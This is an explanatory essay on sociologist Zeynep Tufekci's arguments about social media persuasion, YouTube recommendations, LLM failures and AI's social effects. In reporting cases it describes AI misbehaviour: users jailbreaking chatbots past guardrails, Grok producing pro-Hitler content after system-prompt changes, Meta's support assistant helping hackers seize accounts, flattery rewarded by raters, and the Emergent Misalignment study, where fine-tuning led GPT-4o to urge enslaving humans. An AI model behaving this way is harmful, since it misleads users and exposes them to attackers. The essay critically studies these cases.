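# Zeynep Tufekci on AI Risk, Tech Companies and Regulation

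## Who is Zeynep Tufekci, and what did she learn from social media?

Zeynep Tufekci is a sociologist who studies how digital technology changes politics and public life. She is an opinion columnist at The New York Times and the Henry G. Bryant Professor of Sociology and Public Affairs at Princeton University, where she directs the AI & Society Lab. She is also writing a book on the social implications of artificial intelligence (AI). The lab introduces its work under the heading *Are we having the wrong AI nightmares?* Its members think public debate focuses on utopia or extinction and overlooks more immediate harm, such as a scammer cloning a voice to steal a grandmother's money.

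She started out as a programmer. Live Science lists degrees in sociology and computer science from Istanbul and a doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin. Her early research was on protest, and a talk she gave at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in 2011 drew on a survey of 1,050 protesters from Tahrir Square in Cairo. That work led to her book *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). According to YesPress's summary, it argues that movements that organise online can grow very fast but still lack the resilience of older organisations. She became a monthly contributing writer at the Times in 2015, as she announced in *New place I write*, and later suspended her newsletter, *Insight*, to become a columnist there. In 2022 she was a Pulitzer Prize finalist for commentary on the Covid-19 pandemic.

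Much of what she now argues about AI she had first argued about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube.

### Persuasion that outsiders cannot see

Barack Obama won re-election in 2012 with the help of an unusually large team of data analysts and social scientists, and most of the coverage was admiring. Tufekci, then a fellow at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), responded that November with a New York Times op-ed, "Beware the Smart Campaign". In *My NYT Op-Ed*, a post on the centre's blog, she wrote that the public did not know what data campaigns held on voters, how they used it, or what rights voters had over it. Campaigns had always tried to persuade people, but she argued that large datasets combined with better social science, including randomised field experiments, posed a new kind of threat to public discourse.

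She explained the mechanism six years later in an essay for MIT Technology Review, *How social media took us from Tahrir Square to Donald Trump* (2018). Neighbours who watch the same television news see the same political advertisement and can argue about it. With microtargeting, which uses data about individuals to tailor messages to them, neither neighbour knows what the other received, or why. She says she understated her fears in 2012 to avoid sounding like a curmudgeon. She had asked only for the kind of transparency and accountability that already applied to political advertising on television and radio.

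Even that irritated people. Ethan Roeder, the Obama campaign's data director, dismissed such worries as "malarkey" in a Times piece of his own, *I Am Not Big Brother*. He argued that data let campaigns treat voters as individuals instead of using crude labels like "NASCAR dads", and that campaigns knew no more about anyone's online behaviour than a retailer or a "savvy blogger" did. Mother Jones, in *Obama Data Guru* (2012), pointed out that bloggers do not have detailed donor histories, party files with notes on volunteering, or bulk consumer databases. That seems right, and it is close to Tufekci's own complaint, which was more about who holds the data than about snooping.

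*Smart Campaigns, Meet Smart Voters* (2012), a reply on the CITP blog, proposed that voters forward their campaign emails to a shared site, where software could look for contradictions between the versions. ProPublica had already collected a few thousand emails this way. The reply conceded that online advertisements would be harder to gather, which later proved to be a problem. In her TED talk *We're building a dystopia just to make people click on ads* (2017), Tufekci described how Donald Trump's 2016 campaign had used Facebook "dark posts", which only chosen recipients could see, to discourage some people, including Black men in cities such as Philadelphia, from voting. Facebook would not disclose what the posts contained.

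The 2012 argument is weaker on how well the new campaign methods work. Benjamin Mako Hill, commenting under her blog post, was not convinced that they were much more effective than negative advertising and photo opportunities, and he thought this might be the missing piece. In *Data campaigning*, Baldwin-Philippi (2019) still found the scholarship mixed, although journalists and campaign staff treated data as integral to winning. The alarm about manipulation is justified only if the messages persuade people, but the complaint about secrecy is reasonable either way.

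### Small effects, very large audiences

Part of Tufekci's answer to that doubt is that a nudge too weak to notice in one person may matter when a company applies it to a hundred million. She began the TED talk with the sweets that supermarkets put at a child's eye level beside the till, an arrangement she called a "persuasion architecture". A shop has limited room for sweets and shows every customer the same ones, but a platform can build a different arrangement for each of billions of people and show it to them on a private screen.

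Her main evidence was an experiment on Facebook during the 2010 congressional elections. Some users saw a plain notice about election day, some saw the notice with photos of friends who had clicked "I voted", and a control group saw nothing. The experiment covered 61 million people, and the researchers could match 6 million of them to public voting records, according to Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) in *Social influence and political mobilization*. People who saw the plain notice voted at the same rate as people who saw nothing, according to UC San Diego. Among the matched users, the photos raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points over the plain notice, *Social networks and voter turnout* reports. The researchers estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, 60,000 from people who saw it and 280,000 from their close friends, or about one for every 180 people in the experiment.

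Tufekci told her audience that a 2012 repeat of the experiment, which produced 270,000 extra votes, showed that the first result was no fluke. In the repeat, 96% of users were eligible for both a banner and news-feed stories about friends who had voted, and only 1% for neither. But among the 15 million users whom Jones and colleagues matched to records in 13 states, turnout was 74.08% with both treatments and 73.91% with neither, a gap that chance could explain. After they adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, the estimated difference was 0.24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44.

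The national total is scaled up from that effect. Multiplying 0.0024 by the 14.5 million treated and matched users, then dividing by 0.40 because the 13 states hold about 40% of registered voters, gives roughly 90,000 votes. The same calculation for friends, at 0.001 for each of about five close friends, gives 180,000. The combined 270,000 therefore rests on a tiny, imprecisely measured effect. It is still a fair illustration of her point, since 254 million accounts were eligible for the experiment on a single day.

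She compared these figures with the roughly 100,000 votes that, by her count, decided the 2016 presidential election. The comparison is loose, because the extra votes in the experiments were spread across the country and presumably across both parties. She worried that a platform could choose to remind only one side's supporters to vote. Facebook could do this because it can infer its users' politics, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

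Tufekci also found that the platforms were too large for their own staff to manage. In a 2018 interview with the PBS documentary series Frontline, she described spending hours asking friends at Facebook and Google to look into activists' pages that had vanished without explanation. Facebook then served 2 billion people with a little over 20,000 staff, many of whom worked in engineering or advertising. Tufekci, a former programmer, said that programmers like to write one formula that works for a billion cases, but that no single formula for speech would work in Myanmar, Germany and Canada.

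### What advertising rewards

Thin staffing also saved money, and Tufekci repeatedly traces the platforms' behaviour to how they earn it. She said in the TED talk that what mattered was "the structures and business models" their executives were building, and she did not accuse the executives of wanting a more polarised world. Under the engagement model, a company holds users' attention and sells access to it. Anything that keeps people watching is then worth money, even if it is false, and software that selects for watching time can end up promoting it without anyone having planned that.

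Her example was YouTube, which began to autoplay increasingly extreme white supremacist videos after she replayed videos of Trump's rallies while studying his supporters in 2016. According to the Observer column *In surveillance capitalism, extremism is good for business*, she set up another account to see whether this happened only on the right. Videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders led to left-wing conspiracy theories, and a video about vegetarianism led to one about veganism.

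She turned this into a Times column in March 2018. *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (Ingram, 2018) quotes the column's central comparison of YouTube to a restaurant that "serves us increasingly sugary, fatty foods". The customers' tastes adjust, they want more, and the managers tell the health department that they are only giving people what they ask for. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who worked on the recommendation system, had reached similar conclusions.

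In the talk she had also said that either Facebook was a half-trillion-dollar con whose advertisements did not work, or its influence was of great concern. Facebook could also fall between the two, since an advertisement that persuades one buyer in a thousand can pay for itself without changing most people's politics. The turnout experiments suggest, though, that even a few voters in a thousand can add up.

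Early in 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" and misleading content, a change that Google said would affect fewer than 1% of videos. Tufekci welcomed the change in her Scientific American column *YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm Has a Dark Side*, but called the problem "deep and structural" because the business model still rewarded whatever people watched most. Among other things, she suggested that schools could ask for laptops without YouTube or with its recommendations switched off.

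### Did YouTube radicalise its viewers?

This is the most heavily tested of her claims about social media. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, noted that her exercise was unscientific, though a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions. For her full claim to be true, YouTube has to recommend videos that match people's leanings, the recommendations have to become more extreme, people have to watch them, and watching them has to change people's beliefs.

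Early research partly supported her. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Ribeiro and colleagues analysed more than 330,000 videos on 349 channels and followed nearly 6 million commenters. People who commented on "alt-lite" channels, which flirt with white supremacist ideas without embracing them, were more likely to comment later on openly alt-right ones. Recommendations also led from the milder channels to the extreme ones, though not directly from mainstream news. However, these commenters may have moved to alt-right channels even without the recommendations. In *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, six of the seven studies on extremism implicated the recommendation system.

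Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev came to the opposite conclusion in 2019. They categorised nearly 800 political channels and reported that YouTube favoured mainstream ones. According to Quartz, Tufekci replied on Twitter, "LOL to anyone pretending to study recommendation algorithms without being logged in". Her reply was rude, but the objection was good, because the dispute was about personalisation. Ledwich and Zaitsev's results held only for users with no viewing history, as McCann also pointed out in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*.

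The objection has much less force against later studies, which used viewing histories or real accounts. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated viewers, ranging from very left to very right, on 100 videos each and had them follow the "up next" suggestions. The average slant of the suggestions barely changed. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), it moved from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very-right viewers and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left ones. But the share of suggestions from conspiratorial, alt-right and other problematic channels grew as the viewers followed more suggestions. That share never passed 2.5%, yet over 32% of all the viewers, and up to 40% of the very-right ones, were shown at least one such suggestion.

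In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave logged-in bots the viewing histories of real people. Some bots then watched what the person went on to watch, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. Comparing the two helps separate the system's influence from the viewer's intentions. When bots with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, the old history quickly stopped affecting what YouTube recommended.

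Studies of human viewers suggest that people seek out extremist videos. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues tracked 1,181 people in 2020 for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022). Only 6% watched extremist videos, according to Thought Shrapnel's *An end to rabbit hole radicalization?* (2023). Most viewers of extremist or "alternative" channels already scored high on gender and racial resentment, and they often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. Non-subscribers rarely saw such videos recommended.

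Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, separated the effects of users' choices from those of the algorithm more directly. According to the blog post *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), 1,639 people used their own accounts in late 2020, and half chose videos freely while the rest followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second suggestion. YouTube steered people towards more of whatever they were watching, and towards a narrower and moderately conservative range of content, whatever their politics. The researchers found no path to ever more extreme videos.

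None of this measures belief. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, measured attitudes among 8,883 participants using a replica of YouTube. In three experiments, people chose up to five videos on gun control or the minimum wage from suggestions that were either balanced or tilted three to one towards the side of the video they had just watched. A fourth experiment assigned fixed sequences of videos, some equally extreme throughout and some increasingly extreme. The tilt changed what people watched and for how long, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. However, each session lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers say they cannot rule out slower effects, or effects on a small vulnerable group.

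The strongest studies leave a large gap because they examine YouTube after the changes it made under public pressure in 2019, while Tufekci was describing the YouTube of 2016 to 2018. Chen and colleagues suggest that those changes may explain their result. Noahpinion's *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic* treats the "rabbit hole" story as a myth driven by panic, but the evidence doesn't support that conclusion for the earlier period. Munger makes a better criticism in *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, which is that the debate settled too early on a single feature of the platform. Tufekci's column encouraged that focus by suggesting that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She had a plausible account of the company's incentives but very little evidence about how the videos affected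 viewers.

### The vocabulary of her AI columns

Before a lecture in 2024, she told Joshua Brown, a science writer at the University of Vermont, that she wanted to apply the lessons of social media to AI, which she described as a specific set of technologies with particular weaknesses and costs. In her columns, she assumes readers know several AI terms. A large language model (LLM), the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, is a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations. A system prompt is the set of instructions a company gives its chatbot for every conversation. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run or modify the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual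 tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

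## Why does she say chatbots fail, and is she right?

Tufekci calls an LLM a "plausibility engine", meaning that it produces what seems likely without distinguishing true from false. She used the phrase in a July 2025 column about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and made it the basis of another, *The Unstoppable Force of A.I. Hype Is Meeting One Immovable Fact*, which the Times published on 30 June 2026. The Oman Observer also ran it as *Don't get misled about AI, stop freaking out* (2026). In the 2026 column, she argues that chatbots fail because of how they work, and that for the same reason they cannot do most people's jobs. Either claim could be true without the other.

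### From plausible text to inevitable errors

The likely continuations that an LLM produces are often true, because people write down many true things, but in her account nothing in the process checks them. An invented court case with a believable name and year looks much like a real one. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gave two examples in May 2025. A California judge had sanctioned two law firms over a brief with numerous false citations, and a lawyer for Anthropic had apologised for a citation made up by Claude, the company's chatbot.

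Better training data would not close the gap, she argues. Vile data helps to explain vile output, such as the racist posts that Microsoft's early chatbot Tay produced soon after its release. But a model with nothing except the best peer-reviewed science in its training data would still generate only plausible text, writes Tufekci, in *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown*. (The newspaper that chose this headline for its reprint rather missed the point.)

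Companies also can't fully control the result. Her June column describes two ways they nudge a model. Human raters give its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which over time also rewards flattery. System prompts set out rules in ordinary language, but these are open to interpretation and lose influence as a conversation gets longer. Users can therefore talk a model past its guardrails, which is known as jailbreaking. Her latest example was Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, whose safeguards users had reportedly bypassed almost at once. Anthropic defended itself by saying that no guardrail is insurmountable, and she replied, "Which is exactly the point." She concludes that when a chatbot hallucinates or gives in to a scammer, it is "the technology working the way it was designed".

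Others hold similar views. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* calls LLMs "engines of linguistic automation, not engines of understanding", and Floridi (2025) describes coherent answers that read as if the system had reasoned its way to them. This seems right as a warning to users, but her last step is weak because the argument shows that errors will happen, not how often. A model that invents one citation in ten and a model that invents one in a hundred thousand are both plausibility engines, but a law firm could comfortably use the second.

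### What happened to Grok

For several hours on 14 May 2025, people who asked Grok about a baseball pitcher's salary or the renaming of HBO Max got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk, who was born there, had just shared a video of a procession of crosses that supposedly stood for murdered white farmers. In *For One Hilarious, Terrifying Day, Elon Musk's Chatbot Lost Its Mind*, Tufekci (2025) suspected a change to Grok's system prompt.

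Part of her evidence came from Grok's answers to her questions, which attributed the behavior to such a change and included the alleged wording. Platformer mentioned the exchange and warned that all chatbots hallucinate, so nobody should trust one on a point like this, "Grok in particular". Using those answers as evidence is also awkward given her view that LLMs cannot tell truth from falsehood. In Conspiracy Watch's extract from the column, though, she makes the point conditionally, saying that if a change to a secret prompt was the cause, then a single engineer can affect what millions of people believe.

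Late on 15 May, before the column appeared, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not say who. Two computer scientists speaking to 404 Media had also pointed to the system prompt, since editing it is the quickest and crudest way to change what a chatbot produces. This supports Tufekci's diagnosis, but it does not confirm that the wording Grok gave her was authentic.

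It is less clear that the episode supports her theory. Someone gave Grok an instruction and Grok followed it, even in replies about baseball. Platformer drew nearly the opposite lesson from hers, that chatbots "ultimately … express what their creators tell them to". But Platformer also noted that Grok had often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues, despite his efforts to market it as free of liberal dogma. It seems that an owner can change a chatbot's output a lot, but not very precisely.

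After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, review changes to them and hire a round-the-clock monitoring team. Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. A fake account named Cindy Steinberg had cheered the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and a user asked Grok which 20th-century figure could best deal with such hatred. "Adolf Hitler, no question," it answered, and it went on to call itself "MechaHitler". PolitiFact also documented the post about Hitler.

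In her column of 11 July, Tufekci blames a series of nudges for Grok's hateful output. Musk had asked his followers for "divisive facts" to use in training Grok, and xAI had then added a line to the system prompt telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI's own explanation, reported in a photo caption in another reprint (Tufekci, 2025, *Musk's chatbot started spouting Nazi propaganda. That's not the scariest part*), was that a code update had made Grok rely too heavily on X users' posts. The two accounts are broadly compatible, because a system that imitates the text around it will turn hateful when that text is hateful, particularly if its instructions have just been loosened. xAI's explanation makes the problem sound like one bad update, but two days after "MechaHitler" the company launched Grok 4, which answered "Jews" when a user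 asked it for one word on who was responsible for mass migration to the West.

She also gives an example of a company steering its model in the other direction. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of Black Nazis and female popes after Google had instructed it not to make its pictures excessively white and male. Google temporarily stopped it from generating pictures of people.

### Bad code and bad character

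The best evidence in the July column is a study she mentions in one sentence and does not name, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Jan Betley and colleagues. She writes that the researchers found that "only a bit of fine-tuning on an unrelated aspect" led OpenAI's chatbot to praise Hitler and vow to enslave humanity.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight open-ended questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For instance, the model said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

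They also ran comparisons to find the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Flawed code alone therefore did not cause the change, which seems to have depended on the apparent intent to deceive the user.

This study supports her claim about control much better than Grok does, because nobody had asked for the result and the researchers could compare versions of the model. Her summary leaves out that about four-fifths of the answers were not misaligned, even on questions chosen to show the effect, and that the model was an experimental copy, not the chatbot the public used. The study also provides little evidence about truth, because it concerns how a model behaves towards people, and a perfectly accurate model can still give malicious advice.

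### The cases against customer-service bots

For her June 2026 column, Tufekci needed examples of chatbots failing at ordinary jobs, and she took three from customer service. She writes that "these scary — OK, OK, funny — incidents aren't the result of coding errors", but of the inescapable fact that LLMs do not reason. The examples are much weaker than she makes them sound.

Meta's case is the most recent. In March 2026 the company announced that an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram would be able to reset passwords. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, hackers then took over accounts, including the Obama White House's, by asking the assistant to link them to a new email address. Meta's filing in Maine put the number of people affected at 20,225 or more, according to *This Week in Security*. *In AI blunder, more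 than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports, based on internal documents, that hackers targeted about 34,000 accounts, breached 20,000 and changed the user names of more than 3,500.

Tufekci writes that scammers "essentially talked the AI into" handing over the accounts, but Meta disagrees. Its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the assistant "functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code caused the failure to check that the email address belonged to the account. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users, also blames a bug and dates the possible intrusions from 17 April to 31 May. Meta has an interest in protecting its AI's reputation, but its explanation is specific and consistent with the hackers' own video. Tufekci refers to a scammer's "carefully written prompts", whereas the video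 shows little more than a polite request. A web form without the same check would have been just as easy to exploit. The Times itself had reported Meta's denial about three weeks before her column appeared, but she does not mention it.

Her reading is still partly right. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security (2026) that chatbots are eager to help and vulnerable to trickery, "just like human customer support employees". A person might also have questioned why the Obama White House wanted a new email address. But the assistant had not replaced an attentive human service. The same article quotes a security blog on Instagram's "notoriously poor" human support, which could leave people going back and forth with an automated ticketing system for weeks. Meta also says its automated agents increased the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered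 hacked accounts by 30% in 2025.

NextDraft's *A Plausible Argument* quotes the passage containing her other two examples. She writes that Air Canada disabled its chatbots after they mistakenly promised a refund to a customer, who sued and won. The customer, Jake Moffatt, consulted the chatbot on 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died. It told him that he could travel first and apply for a bereavement fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded him 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission".

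The Air Canada chatbot was almost certainly not an LLM. ChatGPT did not come out until the end of that month, and an Air Canada spokesperson told National Magazine, for *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, that the airline had developed the chatbot before generative AI was available. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. According to downes.ca, the airline's chief information officer had talked about investing in AI and machine learning for customer service, but those terms also cover a lot of older software. Most likely, somebody at Air Canada gave the chatbot the wrong policy. If so, the case shows that companies are careless with automated advice, but it isn't evidence about plausibility engines.

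The McDonald's case is harder to judge. Its drive-through system came from Apprente, a speech-recognition company it bought in 2019, and in 2021 the system was about 85% accurate in ten restaurants around Chicago, according to *IBM Acquires McDonald's McD Tech Labs to Seal Drive-Thru AI Partnership* (2021). IBM then took over, and TechSpot reports that the test spread to more than 100 restaurants, using IBM Watson's language processing. A listing by the software reseller SoftwareOne shows that IBM has since advertised LLMs in its order-taking product, so McDonald's may have used them by the time it ended the test in July 2024. Tufekci's example, hundreds of dollars' worth of unwanted chicken nuggets, could equally have been caused by a microphone problem. ABC News reported that McDonald's declined to discuss the system's accuracy, so it is also unclear how much the viral videos of botched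 orders influenced its decision to end the test.

Her three examples are therefore an assistant that failed because other software lacked a check, a chatbot that was almost certainly not an LLM, and a system that may or may not have been one. The invented legal citations would have supported her argument much better, because they are plausible falsehoods from an LLM.

### Can a plausibility engine prove a theorem?

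Tufekci writes that LLMs do not test whether their outputs are correct or logical, and that "they'll never be able to on their own". Mathematics is a hard test of this claim, because a proof with one false step is invalid however plausible it looks.

A month before her column, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). Someone also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, with the help of Fable. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that it was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In October, OpenAI's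 models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

She could reply that mathematics falls under her own exception for "formal or verifiable domains", where an automated process catches the errors. But a checker can only reject bad proofs, not produce good ones, and Tao's remark suggests that random attempts would not have produced them either. The models found the local smoothing proof a day before anyone put it into Lean.

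Her description of training is also out of date. Besides using human raters, AI companies now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward them for correct answers. These models write out long intermediate steps and often correct their own mistakes. They still generate likely text, but predicting the next line of a proof well may require working out the mathematics.

Tufekci's argument about jobs requires a prediction of which tasks LLMs will fail at. The view that reasoning requires understanding, and that no LLM has any, is a respectable philosophical position, but no such prediction follows from it.

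### Which work is safe?

The June column's reassurance excludes coding and any other work that "can be definitively checked through an automated process". Tufekci says everything else, from surgery to teaching fourth grade, still needs people. Such work takes "at least a bit of common sense", she writes in a passage that Simanaitis quotes with approval in *Dr. Zeynep Tufekci Clarifies A.I*.

Recent evidence partly supports the distinction. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied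 on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is close to what Tufekci would predict of a system that cannot judge its own answers. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, a task that can't easily be graded automatically.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, found faster progress the same month, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. METR also reports improvement on tasks that are hard to score. The gap between checkable and uncheckable work is real, but models are improving at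 both. That is hard to reconcile with her statement that "no upgrades or new model rollouts" will change what LLMs can do.

Her exception is also less clear-cut than it seems, because most jobs mix tasks that a machine can check with tasks that it can't. She lists customer service among the jobs that need human intelligence, but a machine can easily check whether an email address matches the one on an account, and that was the check that failed at Meta. In coding, by contrast, a program can pass all its tests and still contain a security hole, as the examples in Betley's experiment were meant to.

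Near the end of the column she concedes much of this. The industry is now building "digital cages", conventional rule-based software that surrounds a model and checks its results, and such tools "could, in theory, make most human jobs work more like coding". If so, we can't use the limits of a bare LLM to judge which jobs are safe. That depends on how many tasks companies can build reliable checks for, and what those checks cost.

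The answer also depends on how much error an employer will tolerate. Tufekci says that LLMs cannot do most jobs "without skidding into disaster here and there", but people make mistakes too, and employers compare error rates and wages. Simanaitis's test is whether "probably so" is an acceptable answer. It usually isn't for a surgeon, but it may well be for someone taking orders for chicken nuggets, provided that a person can correct the bill.

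Economists do not agree on the outcome either. Two weeks after her column, beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) relayed a statement on AI and jobs by more than 200 economists, AI researchers and Nobel laureates. Its title conflicts with her advice to stop "freaking out" about the subject. A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had surveyed 16 leading economists. Eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth.

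## Why does she think the debate fears the wrong things?

Tufekci believes AI can do great damage without ever becoming as clever as a person. She thinks we already have AI capable of this, which she calls "artificial good-enough intelligence", a play on the initials AGI. In a February 2025 Times column, also published by The Salt Lake Tribune as *The dangerous A.I. nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for* (2025), she defined it as AI that is "fast, cheap, scalable and useful for a wide range of purposes".

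The idea grew out of a question about scale. In a 2023 interview with GZERO Media, she said she wanted less discussion of what happens between two people who use AI and more of "what happens if it's used by a billion people?" The idea had its name by 4 February 2025, the date of a seminar described in Princeton University's *Risks and Turbulence from Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence*, and on 24 February she made it the subject of the Morison Lecture at MIT. Her view of AI was no milder for this, as the lecture announcement, Hadley's *Reminder* (2025), referred to "disruptive and even potentially catastrophic risks".

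On 2 December 2025 she seems to have made this case twice, to radiologists in Chicago and to AI researchers at the NeurIPS conference in San Diego. The NeurIPS audience numbered nearly 10,000, according to AI and Society Lab at Princeton's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025). The argument was especially relevant to the radiologists, because people had long predicted that AI would replace them. Klenske (2025) pointed out in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI* that their conference halls were still full of people.

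### A hundred thousand horses

*Executive Summary*, from her AI and Society Lab at Princeton, describes three errors the lab sees in the debate. In its view, people close to a new technology judge it by benchmarks and by what it does for one user. They picture it as a replacement for something familiar. They also ignore what sociologists know about scale, abundance and the hidden uses of difficulty. Although the summary announces only three errors, its list also includes a warning about chatbots that earn money from advertising.

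The lab explains the first three errors with cars. Early enthusiasts called them "horseless carriages", compared their speed with a horse's, and noted that they left no manure. For one car this was a good assessment, since the owner travels faster, the street is a little cleaner and nothing else changes. Even with ten thousand cars, the few owners get around faster. With ten million, they sit in traffic. By then people have moved to suburbs where they can live only because they have cars, and they have long commutes, more isolation and worse health. Hundreds of millions of cars bring wars over resources and a changing climate.

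Multiplying the effect of one car by 100,000 gives the wrong answer, because roads, housing and oil supplies change in response to the total. A test of top speed doesn't measure these changes. She made the same point about LLMs at MIT, where she said of their improving scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, "that is not the point", according to The Tech's *Zeynep Tüfekçi reminds us to look past the benchmarks* (2025).

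This is a good argument against treating benchmarks as social forecasts, but a poor one against the fears she wants to displace. People who expected the car to replace the horse didn't foresee the suburbs, but they were right that it would replace the horse. King's College London's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026) reports a lecture in which Tufekci used cars and printing to show that the biggest disruptions are rarely the expected ones, and argued that fears of mass unemployment are largely misplaced. Her claim about unemployment has to rest on what AI can do rather than on the history of cars.

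If early commentators usually miss what matters, her own list of nightmares is probably wrong too. She accepts this. She told the MIT audience that she had no crystal balls, and according to Klenske she counted herself among the people who are bad at predicting the future.

### What difficulty was good for

Tufekci bases her own predictions on the fact that institutions often can't observe what they care about. An employer wants to know which applicants are keen, a teacher which students have worked, and a court whether an event took place. Each infers the answer from something that is hard to produce. Tufekci calls such a practice a "mechanism of proof", and the difficulty it depends on a "load-bearing friction". When AI makes that evidence easy to produce, the inference fails, and the institution has to find another filter, which may be more expensive or less fair.

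In her NeurIPS keynote, Tufekci said AI is breaking five kinds of proof. Yin's notes on the talk, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, list them as proof of effort, authenticity, accuracy, sincerity and humanity. Accuracy is included because readers used to take polished, well-cited prose as a sign of expertise, and sincerity because chatbots call themselves "I" and try to please.

The cover letter is her simplest case. As an invented example, suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them would be good at it. Writing a tailored letter takes an evening. Sixteen of the strong applicants write one because they think they have a chance, and eight of the other 80 also write one. Two-thirds of the 24 tailored letters come from strong applicants, so if the employer interviews ten of those 24 people, six or seven should be strong.

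Once everyone has a chatbot, all 100 applicants send tailored letters and the employer learns nothing from them. Ten interviews at random will then include about two strong candidates. The employer might decide to interview only graduates of famous universities. If there are 30 of those and nine are strong, ten interviews will include about three strong candidates. That beats picking at random from all the applicants, but 11 of the 20 best no longer have any chance. Tufekci expects something like this. In *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?*, Ingram quotes the computer scientist Jessica Hullman's synopsis of the keynote, in which gatekeepers fall back on the prestige of an applicant's institution or on connections.

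Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the effect on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for small jobs with a price and a short written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to mid-2024, and used an LLM to score how well each proposal fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average bid was about $149. After LLMs spread, employers would pay far less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Tailoring had been a useful signal before LLMs even though workers spent, on average, less than a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal.

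To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT and simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This made the market less fair but hardly chaotic, since the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%. For employers, lower wages roughly offset getting worse workers.

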